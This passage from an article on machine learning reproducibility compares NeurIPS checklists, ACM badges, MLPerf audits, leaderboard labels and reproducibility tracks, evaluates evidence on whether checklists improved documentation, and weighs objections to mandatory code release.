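For scores of 0.093 and 0.068, n is 2, s is 0.0177 and m is 0.0805, so CV* is 0.247. But if one of two scores is 0, CV* is 1.591 whether the other is 0.001 or 1,000. The largest CV* for three of the methods is 1.591, so an apparently drastic failure may be a tiny difference from zero.

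The release also needs a permanent copy, because authors can edit or delete a GitHub repository at any time. An archive such as Zenodo keeps a fixed copy and gives it a DOI, an identifier that still works if the web address changes. A website that hosts the files may also close. For example, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page links three of the event's past editions to Papers with Code, which closed in July 2025.

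### What NeurIPS and the ACM require

Few institutions demand a release this complete. NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist with questions about code, data, settings and computing resources, and says it will reject papers without the checklist before review. Authors may answer "no" to the question about code, but they still have to offer some reasonable route to reproduction, such as a detailed description or access to a hosted model. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark.

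NeurIPS is therefore stricter about the form than about the files. Reviewers don't have to run any code, and they have little time to do so. NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers in the evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main track's timetable, from May 29 to June 25 for their reviews. If authors promise code and never publish it, the conference has no regular way to withdraw the paper.

The ACM's artefact badges involve more checking. Authors usually apply after their paper has been accepted, and a separate committee examines the files. The "Available" badge requires the files to be in a permanent public archive, but nobody has to test them. For "Functional", the committee confirms that the files are documented, complete and able to run. For "Reusable", it confirms that others could build on them. Separate badges cover reproduced and replicated results. If the files fail, the paper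 is still published without the badge. Readers can't tell such a paper from one whose authors never applied, so a missing badge is weak evidence of a problem.

### Audits and labels on leaderboards

The MLPerf benchmarks have much stricter requirements. Companies such as Nvidia and Google use them to show how fast their computers train and run standard neural networks. The organiser, MLCommons, requires code and logs with the results. Before publication, competitors review one another's submissions, and they have the expertise to find violations and a commercial reason to look for them.

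The rules also target specific ways of cheating. In the training benchmarks, submitters run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, so they can't report only their luckiest seed. In the benchmarks for running a model, one check has been to send the same input repeatedly. If the computer gets much faster, it is probably reusing stored answers instead of calculating them. Another check compares outputs from the speed test with those from the accuracy test, because a submitter could otherwise use a faster, less accurate model for the speed test. MLCommons can also select a submission for an audit, and results that break the rules can be corrected or removed.

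This works partly because each round has only a few dozen submitters, most of them companies that can spare engineers for the work. Organizers of a public leaderboard with hundreds of small entrants can't expect the same from everyone. GIFT-Eval, a forecasting leaderboard from the software company Salesforce, uses labels instead. Submitters provide their scores for each task and state whether replication code is available and whether test data may have leaked into the model's training. Readers can then ignore entries without code. Labeling an entry takes almost no effort, but a "yes" for replication code shows only that some code exists.

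### Reproductions and refutations as papers

Other schemes rely on researchers who check papers after publication. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the challenge is now an official track at its conference, its first dedicated place at a major machine learning conference. Papers submitted to the track must first be accepted by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, whose reviewers do most of the checking. A committee then briefly confirms that they suit the track.

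The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on December 10, 2026. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues won the best paper award for their AuditOwl study of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Two methods each have two papers by different teams, so readers can compare independent attempts. Even this challenge doesn't require code, though NeurIPS (2026) describes sharing it as "strongly recommended" in its call for papers.

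The European Conference on Information Retrieval has a similar track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sensibly allows failed reproductions and bars authors from submitting reproductions of their own work. If failed reproductions weren't allowed, the track would publish mostly successes, and nobody could estimate a failure rate from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to go further and create a track for refutations and critiques. They chose this name because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading story. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and a conference could begin with a pilot. At present, critics often have to publish where few people look. A critique published in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it criticises. In another case, a researcher found that the baseline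 for a new optimiser was badly tuned, but described this only on Twitter because the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

The citation figure somewhat overstates the problem, since many people cite a paper for reasons a critique doesn't affect. NeurIPS has also moved in this direction. One of the 16 papers, a critique by Schaeffer and others of a method for generating text, won an outstanding paper award, and NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label main-track submissions "Negative Results". But neither the award nor the label attaches a correction to the criticised paper, so people who find that paper first may never learn of the critique.

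The schemes differ most in what happens after a failure:

| Scheme | Who checks | When | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Reviewers, who need not run code | Before acceptance | Rejection if the checklist is missing, usually nothing if the code is |
| ACM badges | A separate committee | Usually after acceptance | The paper appears without the badge |
| MLPerf | Competitors, and sometimes auditors | Mostly before publication | Correction or removal of the result |
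| GIFT-Eval | Submitters describe their own entry | On submission | A label on the entry |
| Reproducibility track | Any interested team, then a journal's reviewers | After publication | A new paper, while the old one stays as it is |
| Refutations track (proposed) | Critics, then reviewers who also hear the authors | After publication | A prominent critique |

### Did the checklists change anything?

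The first report on conference reproducibility rules, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and colleagues, 2021), described the NeurIPS 2019 programme, which combined a policy encouraging code, a checklist and a reproducibility challenge. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. It is unclear how much of this rise the programme caused, because sharing was already becoming more common and there was no comparison group.

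Coakley and colleagues also used their survey of 56,800 papers to test whether checklists improved documentation. They fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after the checklist for each of the survey's seven items, such as code, at each of the five conferences. The share of papers reporting an item grew faster after the checklist in only 15 of the 35 cases, which is what one would expect by chance. Documentation had been improving for years before the first checklist.

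This is good evidence that checklists didn't cause most of the improvement, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. Some items could hardly keep rising as fast as before, such as the use of open datasets, which had already reached 91% of papers by 2024. The trend after ICML's checklist is based on only two years, and ICLR never had a checklist, only a guideline about an optional statement.

The method could also miss a sudden jump. For all papers together, the first line ends in 2018 and the second begins in 2019, so an increase between those two years affects neither slope. The share of papers with code rose by 56 percentage points between 2014 and 2024. The first line accounts for about 4 × 4.24 = 17 points and the second for about 5 × 5.76 = 29. That leaves about 10 points for 2018 to 2019, roughly twice the usual yearly rise. The estimate is crude because the lines don't pass exactly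 through the first and last values, but it fits the jump that Pineau and colleagues reported. If the jump is real, the policy on code, rather than the checklist, may have caused it.

Five of the seven items also grew faster at NeurIPS than at the other conferences after 2019, although this would happen by chance about 23% of the time. The clearest change was in the share of NeurIPS papers that described their hardware, which had been rising by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 11.7 points a year. Growth in this item also sped up at the other four conferences, though mostly by much less. A question on a form may be enough to make authors name their GPU, which takes one sentence, but it gives them little reason to spend weeks cleaning up the code for every baseline if they can answer "no".

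Neither study measured whether the papers became easier to reproduce, and both counted any code at all, however incomplete.

### Objections to mandatory release

If voluntary rules have only a modest effect, conferences could make release compulsory. They could accept untidy code and require no support, since authors may fairly object to tidying code they will never use again and answering strangers' questions about it. Releasing raw results takes even less work, because the program has already produced them.

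Checking the files of every submission would take a lot of reviewers' time. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. At two hours each, the checks would take 54,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work, within a four-week review period. Conferences could check only accepted papers, as the ACM's committees usually do, or a random sample of them. If they checked a random 5% of papers, an author who published ten papers with defective files would have a 40% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

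AI agents could do some of this work if they run the code. In the experiment Maier describes, the agents founded a journal whose 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the weakness. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. Only 77 of the 156 "major" criticisms overturned the main conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 "minor" ones. A conference that let agents reject papers based on such reviews would make many mistakes. It could instead have agents run their criticisms as tests and ask people to look at the ones that change a result.

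Mandatory release might also put small groups at a disadvantage. They have no engineers to build containers, and a laboratory with more GPUs could use their code to publish the follow-up paper first. A conference could let authors delay releasing training code for a few months after publication, but still require raw results immediately. Small groups would also benefit from mandatory release, because they are the least able to retrain a large model whose authors released nothing.

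The remaining objection is that companies might stop publishing. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The growing commercial value of AI is a better explanation than the checklists that spread during the same years, since those didn't require anyone to release code. The companies that still publish document their work about as well as academics do. In 378 comparisons by item, conference and year, papers with industry authors had the higher rate of documentation 200 times and purely academic papers 177 times. A strict rule could still drive some companies away, particularly those whose code contains trade secrets.

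Coakley and colleagues propose that conferences expect authors to share code and data by default, and ask those who can't to explain why. That seems better than a rule without exceptions, as long as somebody reads the explanations and an exception for one file doesn't cover the others. Some authors who use open data but don't share their code might find it easier to upload the code than to explain why it's private.
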